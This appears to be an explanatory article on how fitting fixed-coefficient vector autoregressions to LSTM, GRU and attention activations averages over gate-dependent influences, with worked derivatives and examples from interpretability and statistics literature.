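# Regime averaging bias when a fixed-coefficient vector autoregression is fit to gated network activations

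## Fitting a lagged linear model to network activations

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that predicts a set of quantities from their own recent values. Its coefficients stay the same for the whole recording. Economists fit VARs to data such as prices and interest rates, and neuroscientists fit them to signals recorded at several sites in a brain. Neural network researchers can fit a VAR to a network's activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes a sequence, and use the coefficients to map which unit influences which.

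Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, and the attention layers of language models, recompute at every step how strongly one signal passes through to another. One unit's influence on another therefore varies between steps, but a fixed-coefficient vector autoregression (VAR) has only one coefficient for the pair at each lag, so the fit returns some average of those influences. "Regime averaging bias" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for the difference between that average and the influence at a given step. No published study appears to have measured this bias directly in LSTM, GRU or attention units, so the evidence for it comes from algebra, simulation and work on related systems.

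### From activations to a regression

The researcher picks $n$ units, runs the network over a sequence and records their values at every time step or, in a language model, at every token (a word or piece of a word). This gives an activation time series with one vector $x_t$ per step. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) treat the layers of language models this way and measure each layer's autocorrelation, the average dot product between its standardised activation vectors at two positions a given distance apart. They find that it decays more slowly in deeper layers. Their measure gives one number per layer and distance, whereas a VAR breaks the dependence down by pairs of units.

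With $p$ lags the model is

$$x_t = c + A_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + A_p x_{t-p} + e_t .$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, each $A_k$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, and $e_t$ is the prediction error. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $A_k$ is the weight on unit $j$'s activation at lag $k$, meaning $k$ steps ago, when predicting unit $i$'s current activation. "Fixed coefficients" means that the matrices do not change over time.

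Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the summed squared length of $e_t$ as small as possible. With one lag and mean-zero data the answer is short:

$$\hat A_1 = \hat\Gamma_1 \hat\Gamma_0^{-1},$$

where $\hat\Gamma_0$ is the covariance matrix of the units at the same step and $\hat\Gamma_1$ the covariance of each unit now with each unit one step earlier. For more lags, Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, multiply the model by its own past values and take expectations, which yields the Yule-Walker equations, exactly as many as there are unknown coefficients. Only covariances enter them. The recording therefore affects the coefficients through averages over time steps and through nothing else.

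The averaging often extends over separate recordings too. Ding and colleagues treat repeated trials of brain recordings as realisations of a common process and average the covariances across trials, so a single trial can be as short as the number of lags plus one. Fitting a VAR to activations from thousands of texts pools the texts in the same way. This pooling is necessary in practice because the model has $pn^2$ coefficients, or about 11.8 million for a layer 768 units wide with 20 lags.

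The usual companion to the fit is the Granger test. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the definition: series $j$ Granger-causes series $i$ if the past of $j$ lowers the error variance of the best prediction of $i$, when the prediction already uses the past of all the other recorded series. In a correctly specified VAR this means that at least one of the $p$ coefficients from $j$ to $i$ differs from zero. The researcher fits the model with and without those coefficients and compares the residual sums of squares $S_1$ (with) and $S_0$ (without), for instance through

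$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/p}{S_1/(T - p - np - 1)},$$

with $T$ the number of time steps in a single recording. A common measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. It is zero when $j$ adds nothing, and never negative.

Conditioning on the other recorded units matters because it can distinguish direct influence from indirect influence. Ding and colleagues simulated two systems of three series. In both, $Y$ drives $Z$ and $Z$ drives $X$, but the second also has a direct link from $Y$ to $X$. They generated 500 runs of 100 steps from each system. Tests on $X$ and $Y$ alone gave similar results for both. When the regression included $Z$, the apparent influence of $Y$ on $X$ fell almost to zero in the first system and stayed clearly positive in the second.

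### Reading a coefficient

A researcher fits the model to learn whether unit $j$ influences unit $i$, how strongly, and whether it pushes $i$ up or down. The Granger test addresses only whether $j$'s past helps predict $i$. Strength and sign have to come from the coefficients, and with several lags even the sign can be ambiguous. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, $X$ enters the equation for $Y$ with weight 0.16 at lag one and −0.2 at lag two.

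In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model on activations from Pythia-160m, a small open language model, over 50 million tokens. The model re-expresses the activations as learned features and lets each feature depend, with constant coefficients, on features up to 20 tokens back and on other features at the same token. One lagged coefficient, 0.81, links a feature for adjectives of nationality to a feature for the nouns that follow them, and they describe it as a strong causal relation. They concede that attention and activation functions make the network nonlinear, but argue in part that linear approximations can capture much of the variance "within specific contexts". This leaves open what happens when one fit covers many contexts. Other methods, such as Dynamical Similarity Analysis, use linear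 models of activations to compare whole networks.

A VAR coefficient is a weight in the best linear prediction of one unit's activation from the lagged activations of the recorded units. The coefficient for unit $j$ at lag $k$ is the slope of unit $i$ on the part of $j$'s lagged activation that the other lagged values in the model cannot linearly predict. Adding or dropping a unit from the model can therefore change the coefficient even when the network stays the same.

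The fit also depends on which activations occurred. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example in which $y = x^2$ plus noise. Although this relationship stays the same, the best linear slope is 0 if $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, +1 if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and −1 if $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0.

So the least-squares coefficient is rarely "wrong" as a prediction. According to *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024), estimated coefficients stay valid as linear predictions even when the data are non-stationary and the system is nonlinear, although the test statistic built on them is very sensitive to violated assumptions. The harder step is from prediction to influence. Here influence means the effect that a small change in unit $j$ would have on unit $i$, and Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, warn that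 linear models can give inconsistent estimates of Granger-causal links when the dependence is nonlinear. (They used LSTMs as a tool for analysing other data. Here the network's activations are the data.)

### Where the noise comes from

The regression leaves a residual $e_t$ even though a trained network, run without deliberate randomness, is deterministic. The same state and input always produce the same next state.

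Part of it is the input. At each step a new token or measurement arrives, and the past activations predict it only partly. Another part comes from units that nobody recorded. An LSTM, for instance, carries a cell state from step to step alongside the hidden state that it passes on, so a researcher who stores only the hidden state has left out much of the network's memory. The rest is curvature, the difference between the network's actual response and the straight line that the regression puts through it. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) formalises the split. With $\mu(x)$ for the true average response and $\beta' x$ for the best linear approximation,

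$$y - \beta' x = \big(\mu(x) - \beta' x\big) + \big(y - \mu(x)\big),$$

nonlinearity plus noise. If the researcher records the full state and the input and puts both into the regression, the noise part vanishes and the residual is all nonlinearity.

A gate multiplies one signal by another, and a product is not a linear function of its factors, so a fixed coefficient can't fully capture how gating changes a connection. The part it misses goes into the residual $e_t$, where it looks like any other unpredicted variation.

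Two routine residual checks don't reveal regime averaging. The first is whether the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that this holds for the best linear approximation whatever the true response looks like, so it is no evidence of a good model. The second, the last step in Ding and colleagues' procedure, is whether the residuals are white, meaning uncorrelated over time, which is a weaker condition than independence. *Statistical inference of high-dimensional vector autoregressive time series with non-i.i.d. innovations* (2023) notes that a wide range of nonlinear stationary series have a constant-coefficient VAR form with infinitely many lags, whose noise is white but not necessarily independent. A researcher who adds enough lags can therefore get residuals that pass for white from a system whose influences change all the time. *Detectability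 of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) adds that nonlinear feedback need not rule out a VAR-based Granger estimate, but the linear model will not be parsimonious.

Inputs and unrecorded units cause a different problem, because they can produce nonzero coefficients where no influence exists. Elvira's example is breathing, which drives both heart rate and blood pressure. If breathing isn't recorded, a Granger link can appear between the other two even though changing one would not affect the other. If the missing variable instead lies on the path from one recorded variable to another, the effect is real but falsely appears direct. Text has many common drivers. For example, activations at two positions can resemble each other because both reflect the same topic, without the earlier one acting on the later. In a small transformer (the architecture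 of most language models) trained on artificial sentences with a known hidden structure, Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute 55 to 95% of one layer's autocorrelation to hidden variables that the network keeps encoding across many positions. This confounding would also occur in a network without gates, so it should not count as regime averaging.

### Stationarity and constant coefficients

Nearly all accounts of Granger analysis require stationary data. A series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch is the same wherever the stretch begins, so its mean, variance and correlations don't change over time. According to Elvira, the purpose is to keep the prediction-error variances in the definition of Granger causality from depending on $t$. Using constant coefficients adds a separate assumption that one unit acts on another in the same way at every step.

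Stationarity makes the error variance in Granger's definition the same at every step $t$, but the influence in a particular run can still come and go, because that variance is an average over everything that might be happening at step $t$, including every state of the gates. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the assumptions of the standard model as Gaussianity, constant noise variance and linearity, and adds that these imply stationarity in most cases; it does not list constant coefficients separately. *Granger causality on horizontal sum of Boolean algebras* (2018) credits Granger with the remark that without stationarity causality would become time-dependent, present at some moments and absent at others. A quick reader could wrongly conclude from this that stationarity guarantees a constant influence.

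The theory of switching models makes this exact. Basak and Lu, in *Stationarity of Switching VAR and Other Related Models*, study

$$x_t = A_{s_t} x_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

where $s_t$ jumps between a finite number of regimes, each with its own coefficient matrix. Multiply together the matrices that the process actually passes through. If the product shrinks exponentially in the long run (a negative Lyapunov exponent, in the technical term), and the noise meets a mild condition, a strictly stationary solution exists. The matrices themselves may differ as much as they like.

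A series can be stationary even if one of its regimes is unstable. Suppose a unit's effect on its own next value is 1.2 or 0.4, chosen by a coin toss at each step. A coefficient of 1.2 at every step would make the series explode. But the average of $\log 1.2$ and $\log 0.4$ is about −0.37, so a disturbance typically shrinks by a factor of about 0.69 per step, and the series is stationary with finite variance. Basak and Lu show that two unstable regimes can also combine into a stationary process, and that stable regimes sometimes do not.

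Two later papers relax the assumptions, though neither fully covers a trained network. *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models* (2020) proves stationarity, under stated conditions, when the switching probabilities vary with another variable. *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models* (2026) drops the requirement that the noise be independent. Basak and Lu's general result requires only that the matrices and the noise be jointly stationary and ergodic (long-run averages settle to the same values in every run), which would cover gates driven by the input alone. In an LSTM or GRU, the gates also depend on the network's own state, so a researcher has to check stationarity for the specific network.

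Real activations may well fail that check. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared activations from two language models with artificial signals built to be stationary. The autocorrelation at a given lag changed with position in the text for the real activations, but stayed nearly the same for the artificial signals. They also report that a context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance of the current activation vector. They calculated this figure by projecting each vector onto the span of the vectors before it, which lets the weights differ from one token to the next, so it is not evidence that a VAR with a single set of coefficients would do as well.

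Removing the drift would not make the coefficients constant either. The gates would still open and close even if a researcher subtracted the mean at each position or kept only tokens far into the text, where the statistics have settled. The usual stationarity tests check for trends, shocks that never die away, or changes in mean or variance along the recording. They can detect switching when it is so slow that the recording contains only a few switches, but not when it is frequent.

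### A connection that is open part of the time

A gate is a value, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes and multiplies by another signal. The signal passes almost unchanged when the gate is near 1 and is almost entirely blocked when the gate is near 0. A regime is a set of time steps on which the gates, and therefore the influences between units, are about the same.

In a hypothetical network that processes news articles, a gate controls the connection from unit A to unit B. Inside quotation marks, the gate is open and a rise of 1 in A raises B by 0.8 at the next step. Outside them, the gate is shut and A has no effect on B. Quotations make up a third of the text. The network therefore has two regimes, and the conditional influence of A on B, meaning its influence within a given regime, is 0.8 inside quotations and 0 outside them.

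Suppose that A's activations are independent from step to step with mean 0 and variance 1, that the gate is unrelated to A, and that everything else feeding into B is independent noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. If the recording starts at a random point in the text, B has variance $1 + 0.8^2/3 \approx 1.21$ at every step. There is no drift for a test to detect, and the residuals of a fitted VAR would also be white.

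The model has only one lag-one coefficient from A to B, so least squares must fit a single number to both regimes. A value of 0.8 would be right inside quotations but badly off for the other two thirds of the text, while a value of 0 would miss the connection altogether.

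## How LSTM and GRU gates change one unit's influence on another

In the news example, the gate between units A and B did not depend on A's activations. An LSTM or GRU computes each gate partly from its own hidden units, so a source unit can affect a target both by sending a signal through a gate and by changing the gate's value. A signal sent through a gate keeps the sign of its weight, but changing the gate's value can raise the target at one step and lower it at another.

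### The LSTM update

At step $t$ an LSTM takes in an input vector $u_t$ and two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$. It then computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W^i u_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W^f u_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o u_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o) \\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W^c u_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t \\
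h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The $W$ matrices hold the weights on the input, the $U$ matrices hold the weights on the previous hidden state, and the $b$ vectors are constants.

The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates, and $\tilde c_t$ is the candidate, the new content that can be added to the cells. Each cell keeps a fraction $f$ of its old value and adds a fraction $i$ of the candidate. The output gate then sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives.

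Training fixes the weights. Any later variation in one unit's influence on another comes from the gates, the candidate and the cell state.

### Three routes into the cell

Take a source unit $j$ and a target unit $m$ (the letter $i$ is already in use for the input gate). Raise $h_{t-1,j}$ slightly and leave everything else from the previous step alone, including the cell state. The change reaches the target's cell through the candidate, the input gate and the forget gate. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and that of $\tanh$ is $1-\tanh^2$, so the product rule gives

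$$
\frac{\partial c_{t,m}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}} =
\underbrace{i\,(1-\tilde c^{\,2})\,U^c_{mj}}_{\text{candidate}}
+ \underbrace{\tilde c\; i(1-i)\,U^i_{mj}}_{\text{input gate}}
+ \underbrace{c_{t-1}\, f(1-f)\,U^f_{mj}}_{\text{forget gate}} .
$$

Here $i$, $f$ and $\tilde c$ are unit $m$'s values at step $t$, and $c_{t-1}$ is the old value of its cell. The hidden state adds a fourth route, because the source also feeds the output gate:

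$$
\frac{\partial h_{t,m}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}} =
\tanh(c_t)\,o(1-o)\,U^o_{mj} + o\,\big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial c_{t,m}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}} .
$$

*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) and *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) give the same result in matrix form. The matrix of all these derivatives at one time step is the Jacobian.

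### Scaling a weight and reversing it

The candidate term is the weight $U^c_{mj}$ multiplied by $i$ and $1-\tilde c^{\,2}$, neither of which can be negative. Passing it on to the hidden state multiplies it by two more nonnegative factors. So a gate between 0 and 1 can weaken this path or shut it off, but it can't turn a positive weight into a negative influence.

The gate terms have no such restriction. In the forget-gate term, the weight is multiplied by the old cell value, which can have either sign. If the source closes the forget gate, the target's cell keeps less of its old value, which lowers the cell if that value was positive and raises it if it was negative. Similarly, the sign of the input-gate term depends on the sign of the candidate, and the sign of the output-gate term depends on the sign of the current cell.

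Suppose $i = 0.9$, $\tilde c = 0$, $U^c_{mj} = 0.5$, $f = 0.5$ and $U^f_{mj} = -1.5$. The candidate term is $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The input-gate term is zero because the candidate is zero. The forget-gate term is $c_{t-1} \times 0.25 \times (-1.5)$, so the influence on the cell depends on what the cell already holds:

| Old cell value $c_{t-1}$ | Candidate term | Forget-gate term | Total |
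|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.45 | +0.75 | +1.20 |
| 0 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| 1.2 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −0.75 | −0.30 |

If $U^c_{mj}$ were zero, only the forget-gate term would remain, and the influence would be −0.75 at a cell value of 2 and +0.75 at a cell value of −2. An analyst who looked only at the candidate weight would wrongly conclude that the units were unconnected.

All four rows have the same gate values, so sorting time steps by gate values alone would put influences of +1.20 and −0.30 in the same group. For the influence to be roughly constant within a regime, its time steps must have similar cell and candidate values as well as similar gate values.

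An influence that changes sign in the cell doesn't always change sign in the hidden state. With $o = 0.8$ and $U^o_{mj} = 0$, the influence on $h$ is about −0.10 when the old cell value is 2 and +0.40 when it is −2. Setting $U^o_{mj}$ to 1 changes these to +0.02 and +0.28, which are both positive.

Gate terms are largest when the gate is half open, because the factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 at $f = 0.5$ but only 0.0475 at $f = 0.95$. With the forget gate at 0.95, the forget-gate term for an old cell value of 2 shrinks to −0.14, and the total influence is +0.31 instead of −0.30. For small changes, then, gates close to 0 or 1 mostly scale the network's connections.

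A large change in the source can move the target's cell in the opposite direction from the one the derivative indicates. In that same state, with the forget gate at 0.95, the derivative is positive. But if the source then jumps from near −1 to near 1, almost the full range of a hidden activation, the forget gate drops to about 0.49 and the target's cell falls by about 0.24.

### Influence with the gates held fixed

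The influence of $j$ on $m$ can reasonably be defined in two ways. The fixed-gate influence treats the gates as constants and counts only the path through the candidate. The total influence also includes the gate terms. In the table, the fixed-gate influence on the cell is +0.45 in every row, while the total influence ranges from +1.20 to −0.30.

A researcher can compute the fixed-gate influence by treating the gates as constants during differentiation. It describes how a signal would travel through the network if its gates stayed at their current values. Editing unit $j$'s activation and letting the network run on gives the total influence, because the gates respond to the edit. Conditional influence is a total influence in this sense. The recorded activations used to fit a VAR also come from a network whose gates were free to change.

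Confusing the two can hide a reversal in sign. If one unit's influence on another is positive at every step with the gates frozen, the connection may still not always be excitatory, because freezing the gates leaves out terms that could make the total influence negative.

### The GRU

A GRU has no separate cell state. It computes a reset gate $r_t$, an update gate $z_t$ and a candidate $\tilde h_t$, and then mixes the candidate with its old state:

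$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W^r u_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r) \\
z_t &= \sigma(W^z u_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\!\big(W^h u_t + U^h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b^h\big) \\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here a unit with $z$ near 1 takes on its candidate, and a unit with $z$ near 0 keeps its old value. (Some papers, including that of Can and colleagues, swap the roles of $z$ and $1-z$.) The derivative is

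$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial h_{t,m}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}} ={}& (1-z_m)\,\delta_{mj} + (\tilde h_m - h_{t-1,m})\,z_m(1-z_m)\,U^z_{mj} \\
&+ z_m(1-\tilde h_m^2)\Big[\,U^h_{mj}\,r_j + \sum_q U^h_{mq}\,h_{t-1,q}\,r_q(1-r_q)\,U^r_{qj}\Big],
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\delta_{mj}$ is 1 if $m$ and $j$ are the same unit and 0 otherwise, and all gates and candidates are those of step $t$.

The update-gate term, the one with $U^z$, can change sign because it contains the gap between the candidate and the old state. Opening the update gate moves a unit towards its candidate, so the unit rises if the candidate is higher than the old state and falls if it is lower. With $z = 0.5$ and $U^z_{mj} = 1$, the term is +0.20 when the candidate is 0.6 and the old state is −0.2, and −0.20 when the two values are swapped. A GRU state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, so the gap is always less than 2 and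 the term's size can't exceed half of $|U^z_{mj}|$. An LSTM cell state has no such bound. It can grow by up to nearly 1 per step while its forget gate stays close to 1, and the forget-gate term grows with it.

The reset gate factor $r_j$ belongs to the source unit, so closing the gate removes unit $j$ from every candidate at once, although $j$ still feeds the gates. The sum over $q$ captures the indirect influence of $j$ through other units. Unit $j$ changes the reset gate of unit $q$, which changes how much of $q$'s activation reaches $m$. The sign of that contribution depends on $q$'s activation, so a third unit can flip the sign of $j$'s influence on $m$.

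If the derivative treats the gates as constants, the only GRU influence that can change sign is a unit's influence on itself. This influence is the sum of $1-z$, from the state the unit keeps, and $z(1-\tilde h^2)\,U^h_{mm}\,r_m$, from the candidate. With $U^h_{mm} = -2$, a candidate of 0 and the reset gate fully open, the sum is $1 - 3z$, which is +0.7 at $z = 0.1$ and −1.4 at $z = 0.8$. The sum changes sign because $z$ changes which part is larger, while each part keeps its own sign.

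Gates can also change the sign of one unit's influence on a different unit over two steps. If $j$ raises $m$ through one intermediate unit and lowers it through another, the gates on the two paths determine the sign of the total effect, so it can change without any weight changing sign.

*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) includes simpler comparison models that use the GRU's mixing rule without a reset gate, which makes it easier to see what the gate terms contribute. When the gate is constant, its derivative is zero, so only the retained state and the candidate path remain. In the paper's case of a single time-varying gate shared by all units, the gate terms form a rank-one matrix. Each entry is the target unit's candidate minus its old state, multiplied by how strongly the source unit moves the gate. When a source unit opens the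 gate, all units therefore move toward their own candidates at the same step, rising if they were below and falling if they were above.

### The cell state missing from a VAR on hidden activations

An LSTM's next hidden state depends partly on the previous cell state, with derivative $o\,(1-\tanh^2(c_t))\,f$ for each unit. A VAR on $h$ alone does not include the cell state as a variable.

The old hidden state is a poor substitute for the old cell state. It equals $o_{t-1}\tanh(c_{t-1})$, so when the output gate is nearly closed, the hidden state is close to zero whatever the cell value is. With the output gate at 0.01, cell values of 2 and −2 appear in the recording as about 0.0096 and −0.0096. In the table above, the influence is −0.30 at one of those cell values and +1.20 at the other. Even with the output gate fully open, large cell values are hard to tell apart. $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96 and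 $\tanh(5)$ is 0.9999, although the forget-gate term is two and a half times larger at 5 than at 2.

Adding more lags recovers some of what is missing, since the cell state is a sum of what earlier steps wrote into it. The number of lags needed depends on the forget gates. Livi's leading term for the effect of an old cell value on the present hidden state is $o\,(1-\tanh^2(c_t))$ times the product of the forget-gate values in between. If these stay at 0.95, 36% of a cell's content remains after 20 steps, but if they stay at 0.5, less than one part in a million does. A regression with constant coefficients has to use the same lag weights in both cases.

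Leaving out the cell state can also misplace an influence in time. Suppose unit $j$ writes something into $m$'s cell while $m$'s output gate is closed, and the gate opens one step later. The effect on $h_m$ is real, but it appears at lag two and can look like a delayed direct connection. If the same earlier words drove both $m$'s cell and unit $j$, then $j$ can also get a nonzero coefficient because it acts as a proxy for the unrecorded cell, as happened with breathing in Elvira's example.

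Recording $c$ alongside $h$ removes these gaps, although the product of $f$ and $c_{t-1}$ is still not linear. The GRU "collapses the cell state into the hidden state" (*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, 2026), so recording every hidden unit captures its entire memory.

### What the gates do to the network as a whole

Can and colleagues studied how each gate affects the Jacobian's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a small disturbance in a particular direction grows or shrinks in one step. Disturbances with an eigenvalue near 1 last a long time, while those with an eigenvalue near 0 vanish almost at once. Some disturbance grows if the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is greater than 1.

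They analysed large LSTMs and GRUs with random weights and no changing input, and checked the theory against simulated networks. In the simplest case, a GRU whose units are all at zero, the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on $k$ with radius $(1-k)\,r\,a$, where $k$ is the fraction of its old state that a unit keeps and $a$ sets the size of the random weights. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1.6$, the eigenvalues have sizes between 0.1 and 0.9 when $k$ is 0.5, and between 0.82 and 0.98 when $k$ is 0.9, so keeping more of the old state slows the whole network down. Each gate term contains a state or candidate value, so the gate terms are all zero here and fixed-gate influence equals total influence.

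Once the units are active, larger weights into the GRU's update gate or the LSTM's forget gate make these gates behave more like switches and cluster eigenvalues near 1. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly control the spectral radius, which grows roughly with the square root of the scale of the weights feeding the gate. In the limit where the GRU's update gates are perfect switches without a bias, half of the units copy their old value at any given step, so other units don't influence them at that step.

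*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) reports similar results for a continuous-time gated network. The update gate produces slow directions and lets the network hold a value in memory without finely tuned weights, while an output gate makes the activity less stable and adds unstable directions.

Eigenvalues can't show whether individual influences reverse. If the units are split into two groups and every influence between the groups changes sign, the eigenvalues stay the same. Can and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that gates change how long influence lasts, but they don't show whether gates change its sign between a given pair of units. Training will also change the weights, as they acknowledge.

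Livi's later experiments used trained networks. Most LSTM units had a time scale of about two steps and a few had much longer ones, whereas the GRU units' time scales covered a broad range. But these time scales describe how each neuron carries training signals across lags. The calculation deliberately discards the terms that link different neurons, which a map of unit-to-unit influence would need.

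### Negation in networks that read reviews

There is older evidence that the influence of input words can reverse in trained gated networks. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and other recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks tracked the sentiment so far as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Positive words moved the state one way along the line and negative words the other. Near a point on the line, a linear approximation adds up the separate effects of the words, so it cannot treat "bad" differently after "not".

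Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied that problem in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They first used an artificial language whose words had values from −2 to 2. One extra word doubled the value of the next word, and another, which acted like "not", flipped the sign of the next four words' values. They trained networks to track the running total of these values over random sequences of 50 words.

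In the trained GRU, a word worth +1 normally raised the readout, the weighted sum of hidden units that determines the network's verdict, by about 1. After the negator, the same word lowered the readout by about 1, because the negator pushed the hidden state off the line for four steps. A linear prediction based on the derivative of the next state with respect to the input, taken at the state just after a modifier, came to about 92% of the full network's response on average. A linear description therefore worked well as long as it was recomputed for that state. Removing the pair of directions in the hidden state most closely tied to the negator eliminated its effect on the word for "bad".

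They then measured how much reading each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the input, in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Most words, including "the", changed it very little, but some, such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", changed it a lot. After "not", positive words raised the predicted sentiment less than usual or even lowered it, and the effect of negative words was more positive than usual.

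The shifts in hidden state that these modifying words caused were simple. Two components accounted for 96.2% of their variance, with negators in one part of the plane and intensifiers in another. After a single "not" or "extremely", the state drifted back to the line over 5 to 10 steps. The input Jacobian was simple too, and they could approximate it by

$$
J(h) \approx J(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h-h^*)^\top m^p\big)\,A^p ,
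$$

where $h^*$ is a point on the line, each $m^p$ is a direction in the hidden state and each $A^p$ is a fixed matrix. One such term captured 83% of the variation across modifying words, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. In this network, then, a word's influence slides back to normal as the state returns to the line, with no sharp switch between two settings. Sorting the steps after "not" into a single regime would average over that slide.

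The artificial language is stronger evidence of an actual change of sign, because its rules required one. The Yelp measurements show the change in a word's effect relative to its usual effect, so a negative change may only make a strongly positive word less positive. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also cite earlier work in which negation is better described as adding a shift than as multiplying by minus one.

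They found a similar pattern in an LSTM trained on the same reviews. Their ungated network failed to handle modifiers, but they suspected it was merely hard to train, since an ungated network could in principle use the same mechanism.

All of this concerns the influence of input words on the readout, so it doesn't establish that one hidden unit's influence on another reverses. The two are closely related, though, because their derivatives share most of the same factors. *Hyperpruning* (2025) gives the derivatives of an LSTM with respect to its inputs, and the gates, candidate and cell values enter just as they do in the unit-to-unit derivatives, with the input weights $W$ in place of the recurrent weights $U$. In a GRU, the update-gate term carries over in the same way, but the direct candidate path lacks the factor $r_j$ because the reset gate doesn't act on the input. When "not" changes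 the shared factors, it changes them for connections between hidden units as well. Whether a particular connection then reverses depends on its own weights, and a researcher would have to check by comparing the recurrent Jacobian just after "not" with the one at the line, entry by entry.

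## How attention moves influence between lags

LSTM and GRU gates change how strongly the previous step acts on the present one. An attention layer also changes which earlier step the influence comes from. A unit may depend on the previous token at one position and on a token forty places back at the next. A VAR has a separate fixed coefficient for each lag, so fitting one spreads an influence that moves between lags over many coefficients.

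### One head as a weighted sum

A transformer keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of one head at position $t$ as a sum over the positions up to $t$:

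$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, B\, x_s , \qquad B = W_O W_V .$$

Here $x_s$ is the vector that the layer reads at position $s$, usually the residual stream after a normalisation step. The matrix $W_V$ selects what to move, and $W_O$ writes it to the target position. Training fixes both matrices, so their product $B$, the value-output matrix, is the same at every token.

The attention weight $\alpha_{t,s}$ changes with the input. The head computes a query $q_t$ from the target's vector and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ from each source's vector, and compares them:

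$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. This formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one.

Substituting $s = t-k$ turns the sum into an autoregression with $\alpha_{t,t-k}B$ in place of the VAR's matrix $A_k$. The coefficient from unit $j$ to unit $m$ at lag $k$ is $\alpha_{t,t-k}B_{mj}$. The head recomputes $\alpha_{t,t-k}$ at every token, but $B$ stays fixed. All pairs of units share the same attention weight, so when the head attends to a different position, the influence between every pair moves to the new lag at once.

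A layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, so its coefficient at lag $k$ is the sum of $\alpha_{t,t-k}B$ over those heads. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives this expansion for layers that also have bias terms. Because each head's attention weights sum to one, the biases add up to a constant, which a VAR includes in its intercept.

### Autoregressions with moving coefficients

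In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) write a one-layer attention forecast as a weighted sum of transformed past observations and compare it with the VAR equation. They point out that Granger tests and impulse responses (the predicted after-effects of a single shock) need fixed coefficients, whereas attention recomputes its weights for each window of past data.

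Lu and Yang (2025), in *Linear Transformers as VAR Models*, study linear attention, a variant without the softmax. The weight is then just $q_t^\top k_s$. With $v_s = W_V x_s$, they regroup the sum as

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (v_s q_t^\top)\, k_s ,$$

which is a VAR on the keys with a new coefficient matrix $v_s q_t^\top$ at each step. This grouping is less useful for mapping influence. Both $v_s$ and $k_s$ come from the same token, so a change to that token alters the coefficient as well as the vector it multiplies. In Elhage and colleagues' grouping, only the scalar weight has this problem.

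*Geometric Dynamics of Consumer Credit Cycles* (2025) rewrites a linear-attention model as a regression whose coefficients depend on how closely current economic conditions resemble past ones, with no preset regimes.

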